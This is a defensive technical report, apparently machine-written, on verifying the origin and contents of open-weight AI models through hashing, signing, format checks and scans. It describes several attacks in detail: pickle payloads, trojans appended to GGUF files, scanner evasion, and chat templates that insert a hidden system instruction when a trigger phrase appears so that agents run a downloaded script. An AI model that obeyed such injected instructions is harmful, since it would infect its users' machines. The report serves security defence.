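# Verifying where an AI model's weights and code came from and what they contain

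## What a model release contains and what can be checked

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with software that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training sets the weights. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. Verifying such a model means establishing its provenance (where it came from, and by what steps) and, as far as possible, its contents. This work starts with the folder of files in the release, whatever the reason for checking. A company's security team may want to know whether a download will run hostile code, or a developer may suspect that a rival's new model is a relabelled copy of its own. Occasionally, someone claims that a model contains a particular person's memories.

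### The folder

Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example. A user's copy of the release on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, contains 87 files totaling 595 GB, according to the listing in *Kimi K2.7 Code*.

| Part | In this folder | Size | Job | Does it run as a program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | 64 files in the safetensors format, plus an index | about 595 GB | Hold the parameters | No |
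| Configuration | Three small JSON files | about 6 kB | Gives the network's dimensions and default settings | No, though it can name code to load |
| Tokenizer | A vocabulary, its settings and a Python file | 2.8 MB | Cuts text into tokens, the numbered fragments the model works on | The Python file does |
| Chat template | One Jinja file | 2.4 kB | Lays out a conversation as a single text | Yes, in a restricted environment |
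| Loading code | Eight more Python files | about 194 kB | Builds the network, prepares images and tools | Yes |
| Outside libraries | Not in the folder | n/a | Run everything else | Yes |

The weight files contain named arrays of numbers. The names are only conventions until code interprets them, as *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) points out, so the 595 GB compute nothing by themselves. The library first reads the configuration (61 layers, 64 attention heads and so on), builds an empty network of that shape, and then loads the weights and the tokenizer. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) also describes this order. Some releases leave out the configuration. *PushPuppet · Olmo-3-7B-Instruct (post-RL)*, a modified version of a model discussed below, consists of one 27 GiB weight file and a short record naming the base model.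 The software fetches the configuration and tokenizer from the base model's repository, so an examiner who looks only at the release folder misses part of what will run.

Whether a weight file can run code depends on its format. PyTorch, the library most developers use to train models, traditionally saved weights with a Python utility called pickle, and a pickle file can run arbitrary code when a computer loads it. Hugging Face's *Loading models* calls pickle insecure and says the company's Transformers library loads safetensors files when a release has them.

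The release includes Python files because a list of dimensions often cannot describe a new network design, which then needs new code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) reports such custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Transformers runs this code only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option, and the code then has the same permissions as any other program the user starts. The loading instructions in Moonshot AI's repository for Kimi K2.7 Code set that option. The nine Python files total about 208 kB, roughly one part in three million of the download. A security reviewer could read them in a day or two, but nobody can read the rest of the download.

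The chat template is easy to overlook. A chat model continues a single sequence of tokens, and the template turns a list of messages into that sequence, with markers showing who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two models made from the same base, Mistral-7B, that use different markers and would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Anyone can change a model's template by editing a text file, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes, and doing so does not change the weights.

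Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, shipped with no template file. Its message format was in Python code, reachable only through trust_remote_code. Within hours, according to a contributor to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 repository, a third party had uploaded a substitute whose output differed from Moonshot's in conversations that declare tools. The contributor then wrote a closer template, which worked in Transformers but failed on some tool calls in llama.cpp, another program for running models, because of a variable name conflict. The same weights can therefore behave differently on two machines because of the template or the program running them. Moonshot's README for K2.7 Code specifies a range of Transformers versions and recommends three other programs for running the model. A full description of what a user ran would also have to include the program and its version.

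### How one set of weights becomes another

Before training, the weights are random numbers. A training program gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have made the actual next token more probable, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. This first stage, called pre-training, repeats these steps over an enormous body of text and produces a base model. Any set of weights saved along the way is called a checkpoint. Each passage makes tiny adjustments spread over billions of weights, on top of the adjustments from every other passage, so an examiner cannot find a name by searching the weight file.

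Few people who publish models start from random numbers. Four procedures make new models out of old ones.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing checkpoint, and it changes the weights somewhat. In *Olmo WildChat*, the Hugging Face user xiaoqingsun004 fine-tuned a checkpoint of Olmo 3, a model family from the US non-profit Ai2, on a sample of 10,000 conversations from a public collection. The new weights descend from Ai2's, meaning that the user produced them by altering Ai2's weights.

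A merge combines the weights of two or more checkpoints by arithmetic, without training, so the merged model has at least two lines of descent. The simplest method is averaging, where a weight that is 0.20 in one parent and 0.30 in the other becomes 0.25 in the merged model. The parents' weights must have matching shapes, and in practice the parents usually share an ancestor.

Quantization rounds weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes about 29 GB at 32 bits per weight. LM Studio Community's *Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-GGUF* contains the same model in files of 7.76, 5.99 and 4.47 GB, or about 8.5, 6.6 and 4.9 bits per weight. Rounding can give two slightly different weights the same stored value, and converting the file back to a wider format does not recover the original weights.

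Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may pick up the teacher's knowledge, style and mistakes, but it does not copy the teacher's weights. The two models can have different architectures and still produce similar outputs. Under this report's definition, a distilled model does not descend from its teacher. Many arguments about copied models depend on this distinction between copying weights and training on outputs.

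Different groups may carry out several of these steps on the same model. When Google announced a tool for signing models, it described a common sequence in which one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds it into an application, with the files passing through a public or internal repository in between. Moonshot describes K2.7 Code as "built upon Kimi K2.6", which suggests that it trained the K2.6 weights further, though the phrase could also mean a looser connection between the two models.

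### Four questions

"Is this model genuine?" runs together four questions that need different evidence:

- Are these the files the developer published?
- Does anything in them run?
- Which earlier models do the parameters descend from?
- What has the model learned?

*Olmo 3 7B Instruct GGUF*, uploaded to Hugging Face by the user jondale, is a version of Ai2's Olmo 3 7B Instruct with the weights quantized to about 4 bits and one condition added to the chat template. Hardly a byte of the weights matches Ai2's files, though jondale says the release was made directly from Ai2's model. *Why this model exists* describes a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code that the uploader expanded from 4-bit to 16-bit storage, with no further training. The files differ from Moonshot's throughout, but if the conversion was as faithful as the uploader claims, the model has learned exactly what Moonshot's has.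 Someone who compared only file hashes (short values computed from a file, which change if any bit of it does) would conclude that both releases were fakes.

A model whose weights come from a known original can still include dangerous code. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attack in which someone downloads a harmless model, leaves the weights unchanged, adds a malicious payload to the Python files and uploads the result as an improved version. Any comparison of the parameters would show a perfect match with the original.

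A developer's signature is a cryptographic value showing that the holder of a certain key approved the files. It is good evidence of where the files came from, but a signed release can still contain code that runs on the user's machine. Moonshot's genuine release, for example, includes nine Python files. A signature is also little evidence of what the model learned. Google's guarantee assumes that nobody had compromised the training infrastructure, and if someone had poisoned a developer's training data, the developer would sign the poisoned model in good faith.

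A clean scan for malicious code is also not enough to answer the fourth question. Microsoft treated tampering with a model's code and tampering with its weights as separate threats when it announced a scanner for planted behaviours. Ordinary malware tools address code tampering. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a certain trigger appears in the input. It can be entirely in the weights, where a malware scanner would not detect it.

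A complete and accurate record of a model's lineage does not show what the model learned. xiaoqingsun004 names both the parent checkpoint and the collection that the 10,000 conversations came from, but finding out whether the model can repeat any of those conversations requires testing it.

### What an examiner can get at

An examiner who has the weights can hash the files, read the code, compare parameters with those of other models and run the model on any input while recording what happens inside the network. They can also run it on an isolated machine with a fixed version of every library. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights because it analyzes how the model distributes its attention over the input. The main obstacle is cost. Kimi K2.7 Code would take about 2 TB of storage at 16 bits per weight, and running it requires hardware that few individuals own.

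Many people can reach a model only through an API, a connection that sends their prompts to someone else's computer and returns the replies. They have no files to hash or parameters to compare. Any loading code runs on the host's machine, so it doesn't endanger theirs, but they can't inspect it. They can still send thousands of questions and study the answers, and some services also return token probabilities. But the host chooses the template, the numerical precision and the software that runs the model, and may add its own instructions. Moonshot, for instance, warns that chat about video works only through its official API for now. When two services that advertise the same model answer differently, the cause could be a different model or any of these differences in how the host runs it.

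A cooperative developer can supply the training data, training code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, which no finished file contains. Ai2 is unusually open about these. In its description of Olmo 3, reproduced in LM Studio's *olmo-3-7b*, it names the training dataset and promises to release all code, checkpoints and training details. With such material, an examiner can take two successive checkpoints and check whether training on the stated data would turn the first into the second. Moonshot's README for K2.7 Code has benchmark scores and settings but no account of the training text. Even a cooperative developer decides what to hand over, so the examiner still has to test the records against the weights.

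### How much a result is worth

Apart from a hash comparison, few of these checks give a plain yes or no. Suppose a model of unknown origin makes the same peculiar spelling error as a known model, A, and someone claims that it descends from A. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if a stated rival is true

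To estimate the two probabilities, the examiner needs control pairs, which are pairs of models whose relation is already known. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of 100 known fine-tunes of A make the error and 3 of 100 independently trained models do. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.03, or 30. The examiner multiplies the odds from before the test by this ratio. If other evidence had put the odds of descent from A at 1 to 10, they become 30 to 10, a probability of 75%, which still leaves a 25% chance that the model was trained independently.

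A likelihood ratio is almost meaningless without the alternative explanation it was calculated against. If 60 of 100 models distilled from A also make the error, the ratio for inherited weights over distillation is only 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5. The error then hardly helps to decide whether a model inherited A's weights or learned to imitate its outputs.

The same arithmetic explains why it is much easier to show that something is in a model than to show that it is not. If a search finds a backdoor in 20% of the models that have one and raises a false alarm on one clean model in a thousand, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.001, or 200. The ratio for no alarm is 0.80 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.8. If the examiner initially thought that 1% of such models have a backdoor, an alarm raises the probability to about 67%, while no alarm lowers it to 0.8%. Repeating the search is of limited help, because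 a method that missed a backdoor once will tend to miss it again for the same reason. Microsoft, for example, reports that its scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. It says users should treat the scanner as one component among several.

An examiner can show that something is absent when there are few places to look. For example, an examiner can go through all 87 files in a release and establish that a folder contains no Python. Testing cannot cover a model's possible inputs in the same way. Kimi K2.7 Code has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are about 10^104 different prompts of just 20 tokens, and no test will ever try more than a tiny fraction of them.

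## Confirming that the files are the developer's

An examiner can determine exactly whether a folder holds the files a developer published, as long as the developer provided something to compare them with. The examiner computes a hash for each file and checks it against a list the developer vouched for. The hard part is knowing that the list came from the developer. Most releases have no signed list, so people rely on the name at the top of the release's web page.

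### Why the name on the page is not enough

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer identified a counterfeit that reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the counterfeiter copied OpenAI's model card (the description page) almost word for word, including the link to the real documentation. The only change was an instruction to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows machines.

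The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns.

The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the genuine model was at openai/privacy-filter and the counterfeit at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Anyone who had followed a link from OpenAI's site, or checked which account OpenAI publishes from, would have quickly caught the fraud. Comparing the two file lists would also have revealed the added scripts. The model card, downloads and likes were useless as evidence because the counterfeiter could copy the card and inflate the counts.

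An account can change owners while keeping the same name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone else can register its name. Programs that load models by that name will then fetch whatever the new owner uploads. If the old owner deleted the models, users see an error until someone takes over the name. But if the old owner first transferred the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, so the programs keep working until an attacker registers the old name and breaks the redirect.

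Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model with a hidden payload and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models under names that anyone could re-register. Google, which heard about the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI customers, but not scripts that download from Hugging Face directly.

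### The check, step by step

An examiner first specifies the exact revision to check. Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, and Git gives every saved state, or commit, an identifier computed from its contents. Loading a model by name alone normally fetches the latest commit, so Unit 42 recommends specifying the commit as well. An attacker who takes over the name can't put different files under the old identifier, so the download fails instead of delivering a substitute. The revision also matters when no one has tampered with the files. NVIDIA (2026) lists two versions of its model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning under one name, one of 61.32 GB and one of 20.1 GB, both marked as signed. A report that someone "verified Nemotron 3.5 Lightning" would not identify which version they checked.

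The next step is to hash every file, usually with SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to 32 bytes. The hashes for the 87 files of Kimi K2.7 Code would total less than 3 kB. A processor that hashes 1 GB per second would get through all 595 GB in about ten minutes. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* instructs users of its open Granite models to check first that Git has fetched the actual weight files and that nobody has added, removed or changed anything in the folder. Git can leave small placeholders where the large files belong, and the hashes would then fail to match even if nobody had tampered with the files.

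The examiner then compares these hashes with the developer's list, called a manifest. A hash printed on the download page is enough to detect a corrupted download, but it is poor protection against an attacker, who can replace the hash along with the file. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* makes the same distinction. NVIDIA's software checks downloads against checksums automatically, while the customer runs the signature check separately.

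For this reason the developer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can test the signature with the matching public key.

The last step, which is easy to skip, is to confirm that the key holder is the claimed developer. Counterfeiters can sign files too. If the owner of Open-OSS had signed the fake Privacy Filter, the signature would have passed every mathematical test, because Open-OSS really would have signed it. The user has to tell the software whose signature to expect, and learn that from somewhere other than the download page.

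IBM's instructions for this step depend on the Granite version. For models up to 4.2, the user enters an IBM email address and the IBM login service that verifies it, and verification fails if anyone else signed. From Granite 5.0, the user checks that the signer's certificate traces back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, and that three certificate fingerprints match the ones on IBM's website. DigiCert issues certificates to many customers, so the user needs the fingerprints to confirm that IBM was the signer. The software prints the fingerprints but doesn't compare them, so a user who looks only for a success message would skip this check.

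### The OpenSSF format and Sigstore's log

The tool in these examples comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its first stable version in April 2025. OpenSSF later published the file format as a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a signature file that lists every file in the release with its hash and includes one digital signature over the whole list. The signature is detached, meaning it is stored in its own file beside the model, so it works with any model format and the developer doesn't have to repackage anything.

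Signing a single manifest of file hashes suits large models. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, explains that signing each file separately would let the files in a release become mismatched and would leave users with many signatures to check. With one manifest, a computer can hash the files in parallel, and a user who needs only the safetensors files from a repository that also has pickle files can verify just those. The software first validates the signature, then compares each expected hash in the manifest with the hash of the file on disk, and the whole check fails if any of them differ.

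OMS leaves the choice of key system to the developer:

| Key system | How a user learns whose key it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | Gets the public key from the developer by a trusted route | A thief can sign until users hear of the theft |
| Self-signed certificate | The same, since the name on the certificate is only the signer's own claim | Anyone can make one in any name |
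| Certificate from an authority | The authority vouches for the holder | The developer must still guard a private key |
| Sigstore | A short-lived certificate names a login identity, such as an email address | Whoever controls the login can sign |

OpenSSF's tool uses Sigstore, a free signing service, by default. In the process that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the developer's training software proves its identity through an ordinary login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, and the developer publishes proof of the log entry with the model. Users can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired, and the developer doesn't have to protect a long-lived key.

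The log also makes secret signing difficult, because an employee who signs an unauthorized model in the company's name leaves a public entry that the company can find. Google adds that the log prevents an attack in which different users receive different versions of what is supposedly the same model. Both benefits depend on people checking the log. An entry doesn't stop anyone from downloading a bad model, and a company that never monitors its own entries may not learn about an unauthorized signature until a customer complains.

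### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM announced signatures for all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, but it still calls the feature experimental in its instructions.

In a prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's model-sharing site Kaggle takes a different approach and signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account identity. OpenSSF is somewhat optimistic in saying that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. Automatic signing would also have given the false Privacy Filter a valid signature, in the name of Open-OSS, and a user who didn't notice the wrong name on the page might not notice it in the signature either.

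*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%, and only two verified organizations had any. Signing Git commits is an older method than OMS. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), outsiders couldn't check these signatures independently because Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys. The share of signed repositories is probably higher now that IBM signs its releases, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026, so there is no good basis for saying how much higher.

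Few systems require signatures, even where they exist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how data centers load models, reports that developers like NVIDIA sign their models but that verification at download is still manual. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings. An attacker can then edit the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole folder and checking the signature when the model runs would block the attack, but this practice is rare on open model-sharing sites.

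### Quantized copies

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, often made by someone other than the developer. A signature on the original weights can't verify the quantized file, because quantization changes nearly every byte. The person who made the quantized file could sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who put a backdoor in the file could sign it just as validly. The signature would show who made the file, but not whether it is a faithful conversion.

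The direct test is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, the usual format for quantized models, to see whether an outsider could do this from the published information. None recorded everything necessary, because all of them left out the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings of the quantization program). The build environment can cause tiny differences in rounding, which can change the scale the program picks as the best for a small block of weights, and therefore the bytes in the file.

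This doesn't make the 198 files suspect or rule out reproducing them. Liu and Tsai took eight files from four repositories whose publishers disclosed most of their inputs. After supplying a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical output on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. For now, an examiner has to work out the missing details for each file. If publishers adopted that setting and recorded their inputs, an examiner could check a quantized copy against a signed original by comparing hashes.

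### Signed records of how a model was made

Missing build information is the sort of gap that an attestation, a signed statement about how something was made, could fill. CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity for signing:

1. The developer signs the files, so users can establish who released them and that nobody has changed them since.
2. Signatures form a chain. Someone who fine-tunes a signed model signs the result together with a reference to the original, and users can follow the references back.
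3. Attestations carry structured details about data, process and test results, and an organization's software can accept or reject a model on that basis.

The NVIDIA and IBM signatures described above are at the first level.

Conventional software already has a format for the kind of record that the higher levels need, called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that a SLSA build record identifies the system that built a program, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything that went into it. A similar record for a quantized model would name the original weights, the quantization program and the compiler settings. Training is much harder to document and check in this way. CoSAI states explicitly that a signed record only proves who made a claim, and that users decide whom to believe and withdraw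 their trust from anyone they catch making a false statement.

Governments have put more effort into bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a product. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 (2026) published minimum contents for an AI bill of materials in May. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), lists seven groups of information: the bill of materials itself, the overall system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Each model's entry should include its producer, version and hash, according to SecurityWeek. The French agency describes the G7 document as guidelines and expects it to change. In separate guidance from March 2026, the US National Security Agency and its allies told organizations to use verified model versions and to check hashes and signatures, according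 to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

A hash in a bill of materials lets a buyer confirm that a listed model is the one in the product. It can't reveal a component that the producer left out, and many producers would have trouble completing a bill of materials. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Their metadata listed a base model for 29.6% of them and a training dataset for 7.1%. Some of the models with no base model listed were trained from random weights and have none to list, but all of the models had training data.

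The most ambitious proposal, Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026), outlines a chain of signed records linking the training data, the weights, any quantized version, the running service and each individual answer. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal and has no status as a standard. Its check on quantized models also has a weakness. Verifiers would reject a quantized model if its weights differ too much from the original, but Liu and Tsai found that a small, carefully placed edit can stay within such limits, so they prefer exact reproduction.

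### What a valid signature leaves open

A thief with a developer's private key can sign anything, and the signature will verify. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce this risk, but someone who takes over the developer's login can request a new certificate. The public log would then contain an entry that the developer didn't make, which helps the developer discover the theft but does little for people who downloaded the model before the discovery.

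An intruder can also change a model before the developer signs it. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed and shipped the result. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signature can't reveal tampering between the end of training and signing. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. It also advises users to verify a model immediately before loading it, since somebody could alter the files after an earlier check.

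Finally, a developer may unknowingly sign a bad model. If the developer later withdraws that version because of a security problem, the signatures on old copies will still verify, so an examiner should also check whether the developer still endorses that version.

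## Checking the files and code for anything that runs

Even in a genuine release, an examiner who opens the files carelessly may set off the very thing they are looking for, so it is best to start with checks that only read bytes and leave running the model until last:

1. Identify the format of each weight file.
2. Account for every byte in it.
3. Read the chat template.
4. Read the loading code.
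5. Check the libraries that will load the model.
6. Run the model for the first time on an isolated machine with no network connection.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Pickle can save almost any Python object, and this flexibility makes it dangerous. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Some supply numbers and text, one looks up a function by name, and another calls that function. An ordinary model file uses these last two to call the function that turns raw bytes into an array of weights. A malicious file can use them to call a function that runs operating system commands. The command runs while the file is loading, before the user has typed a prompt.

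*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two such files in the repository cgruzicka/test-lora-weights. When loaded in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, read sensitive files and opened connections to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's standard loading function has by default rejected pickle files that call anything outside a short approved list. Older installations, and scripts that turn the restriction off, are still at risk.

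A safetensors file contains no instructions to run. Its first 8 bytes give the length of a header, the header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the arrays fill the rest of the file. The loader copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to specify a function call, so opening the file can't run code unless the loader has a bug that a malformed file can exploit.

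GGUF stores more in a single file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a header and a table of metadata, followed by a table of tensors (the arrays of weights), padding, and then the weights. The metadata normally includes the tokenizer and the chat template, so a user needs only one download. The usual C++ software runs the template in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system.

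The examiner should identify a format from the file's contents, because anyone can rename a pickle file so that it ends in ".safetensors".

### Accounting for every byte

Suppose the header of a safetensors file takes up 32,768 bytes and lists 7 billion weights of two bytes each. The file should then have this size:

8 + 32,768 + (7,000,000,000 × 2) = 14,000,032,776 bytes

If the file on disk is 14,009,032,776 bytes, 9,000,000 bytes are unexplained, which is enough room for a complete program. The number of weights has to come from the header, because names like "7B" are rounded. Ai2's Olmo 3 7B takes about 29 GB at four bytes per weight, so it has roughly 7.25 billion weights. An examiner who assumed exactly 7 billion would mistakenly find half a gigabyte of unexplained data in an intact copy stored at two bytes per weight.

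The safetensors library does this calculation itself and, as Düzgün points out, rejects any file whose declared tensors don't fill it exactly. Programs that run GGUF files don't check this. They read only the parts that the header points to, so the examiner has to work out where the last tensor ends and compare that with the file size.

An exact match doesn't prove that all the declared bytes are weights. Someone could declare an extra array that the network never uses, so the examiner should also compare the arrays' names and shapes with the model's design. Neither check would find data hidden in the values of the real weights.

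### The November 2026 campaign

On 26 November 2026, security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows program appended after the weights. Programs like llama.cpp and LM Studio don't read that part of the file, so the models worked normally. The appended program was a remote access trojan. According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), it could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. The chat templates were clean at first, but on 26 November the attacker replaced them with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a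 line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. Running that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

According to Düzgün, the model only displayed the command, and a user had to run it to infect the computer. Some reports give the impression that using the model was enough. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) opens by saying that the models "were rigged to infect the people who ran them", though it explains further down that loading them does nothing. Düzgün's headline has "2400+ Victims", but the article acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many people ran the command. The download count kept rising until Hugging Face removed the models, reaching 2,807 by 29 November according to 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*.

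The other account, timdedid, published three models with no hidden program. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack targeted AI agents, setups in which the model can run commands itself. The user didn't have to copy anything, but the attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

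On 24 November, reading only the template of a Mir2k model would have revealed nothing wrong, but counting the file's bytes would have exposed the extra program. A hash of the GGUF file recorded that day would have revealed the later change to the template, because the template is stored inside that file. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Cornelißen found a model still available from Ollama, a program for running models that has its own online library, with the same SHA-256 hash as one of the malicious files.

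### Surveys of chat templates

A template is usually short enough to read in full. The examiner should read the copy inside the downloaded file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. The examiner should then compare the downloaded copy with the developer's original and look for added instructions, or for conditions that depend on what the user types.

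Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, later tested such templates in the lab with researchers from Fujitsu. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports about 72,000 queries to 18 models. When the trigger phrase appeared, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In a separate test, the models gave out links chosen by the attacker more than 90% of the time. Without the trigger, the researchers measured no change. Models that followed instructions better were also more likely to follow the hidden ones. These tests show that the attack works, but they don't measure how often attackers use it.

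Three surveys of public files give some idea of that. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson looked for suspicious templates on behalf of Splunk, which sells security and data analysis software. *Canary* is an audit by the developer of a template scanner. Düzgün's scan covered both templates and hidden programs.

| Survey | Coverage | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson (vendor's figures) | 156,838 GGUF models, January 2026 | Grouped identical templates, then inspected about 50 unique ones | None malicious |
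| *Canary* (tool developer's figures) | About 185,000 models and over 130,000 templates, undated | Applied fixed rules to the template code without running it | 24 flagged: 20 that try to run code, 4 that change the model's answers |
| Düzgün (tool developer's figures) | 3,273,389 repositories, November 2026 | Scanned templates and looked for bytes after the weights | 5 malicious models |

ThreatRoundup says Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 templates. Five malicious models would then be about one for every 114,000 templates, compared with about one in 5,400 for *Canary*. Most of the gap could come from what each survey counted. Twenty of the 24 templates in *Canary* try to break out of the template engine and run code. JFrog, another security company, knows of only one public case where this works, in versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72, so someone looking for live threats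 might reasonably leave such templates out. The *Canary* page claims zero false positives but describes the tool's findings as "review prompts, not verdicts", so its 24 templates are better understood as suspicious than as confirmed attacks.

Hodgkinson's result is fairly credible because a security vendor has little to gain from announcing that it found nothing. But it describes January, ten months before the Mir2k uploads. The scanner also fetched only about the first 20 MB of each file, which was enough to get the template but would have missed a program at the end of the file.

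Malicious templates therefore seem to be very rare among public models, though unusual ones are common and most of those are harmless. Hodgkinson found that differences between the template in a file and the one on the repository page generally came from people adapting a model to different software. In a case like jondale's version of Olmo 3, which adds one condition, an examiner has to read the condition to tell whether it is harmless.

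### Why scanners miss things and raise false alarms

Hugging Face scans uploads automatically, but Cornelißen notes that, according to its documentation, the virus scan only covers files under 2 GB. Many weight files are larger. Fogel reports that Pillar's poisoned test files passed every automated check on the site.

A scanner can also misread a file it does examine. In February 2025 ReversingLabs, a security company, reported two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) estimates from screenshots that the models had been there for more than eight months. The attackers had deliberately damaged the part of each file that came after the malicious instructions. Python follows pickle instructions one at a time, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the damage.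 Picklescan stopped with an error and failed to report the dangerous functions. Hugging Face has since improved how it handles broken files.

The scanner and the loader are different programs, so an attacker can look for a file that they interpret differently. The Mir2k files exploited a similar difference. llama.cpp read each file as an ordinary model, while the PowerShell command treated it as a container with a program at the end. An examiner should therefore count a file that a scanner can't fully read as having failed the check.

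Picklescan also relied on a list of known dangerous functions. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that researchers at the security company Checkmarx found other functions that could run code but weren't on the list. A list of permitted functions is safer because it rejects any function not on it, but it also blocks some legitimate models.

False alarms are a practical problem because there are so many files. If a scanner wrongly flagged one harmless template in a thousand, a scan of 572,184 templates would produce about 570 false alarms alongside Düzgün's five real finds. Security researchers also upload models that run a harmless command to demonstrate a weakness, and a scanner that correctly detects the command can't easily distinguish it from an attack.

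Rebuilding the file avoids some of this guesswork. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, writes a new GGUF file with the same weights but without the hidden data. The new file has a different hash, so the examiner should check the developer's signature before rebuilding and keep the original as evidence. Cornelißen recommends reading the tool's code before using it, and preferably running it in isolation.

### Loading code and the diffusers flaws

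The examiner then reads every script and Python file in the release, including files the instructions don't mention. Code needs an explanation if it downloads something, starts another program, decodes a long block of unreadable text or opens files outside the model's folder. The loader.py file that HiddenLayer found in the counterfeit Privacy Filter would have failed this check. The configuration can also point to code in another repository, which the examiner has to find and read.

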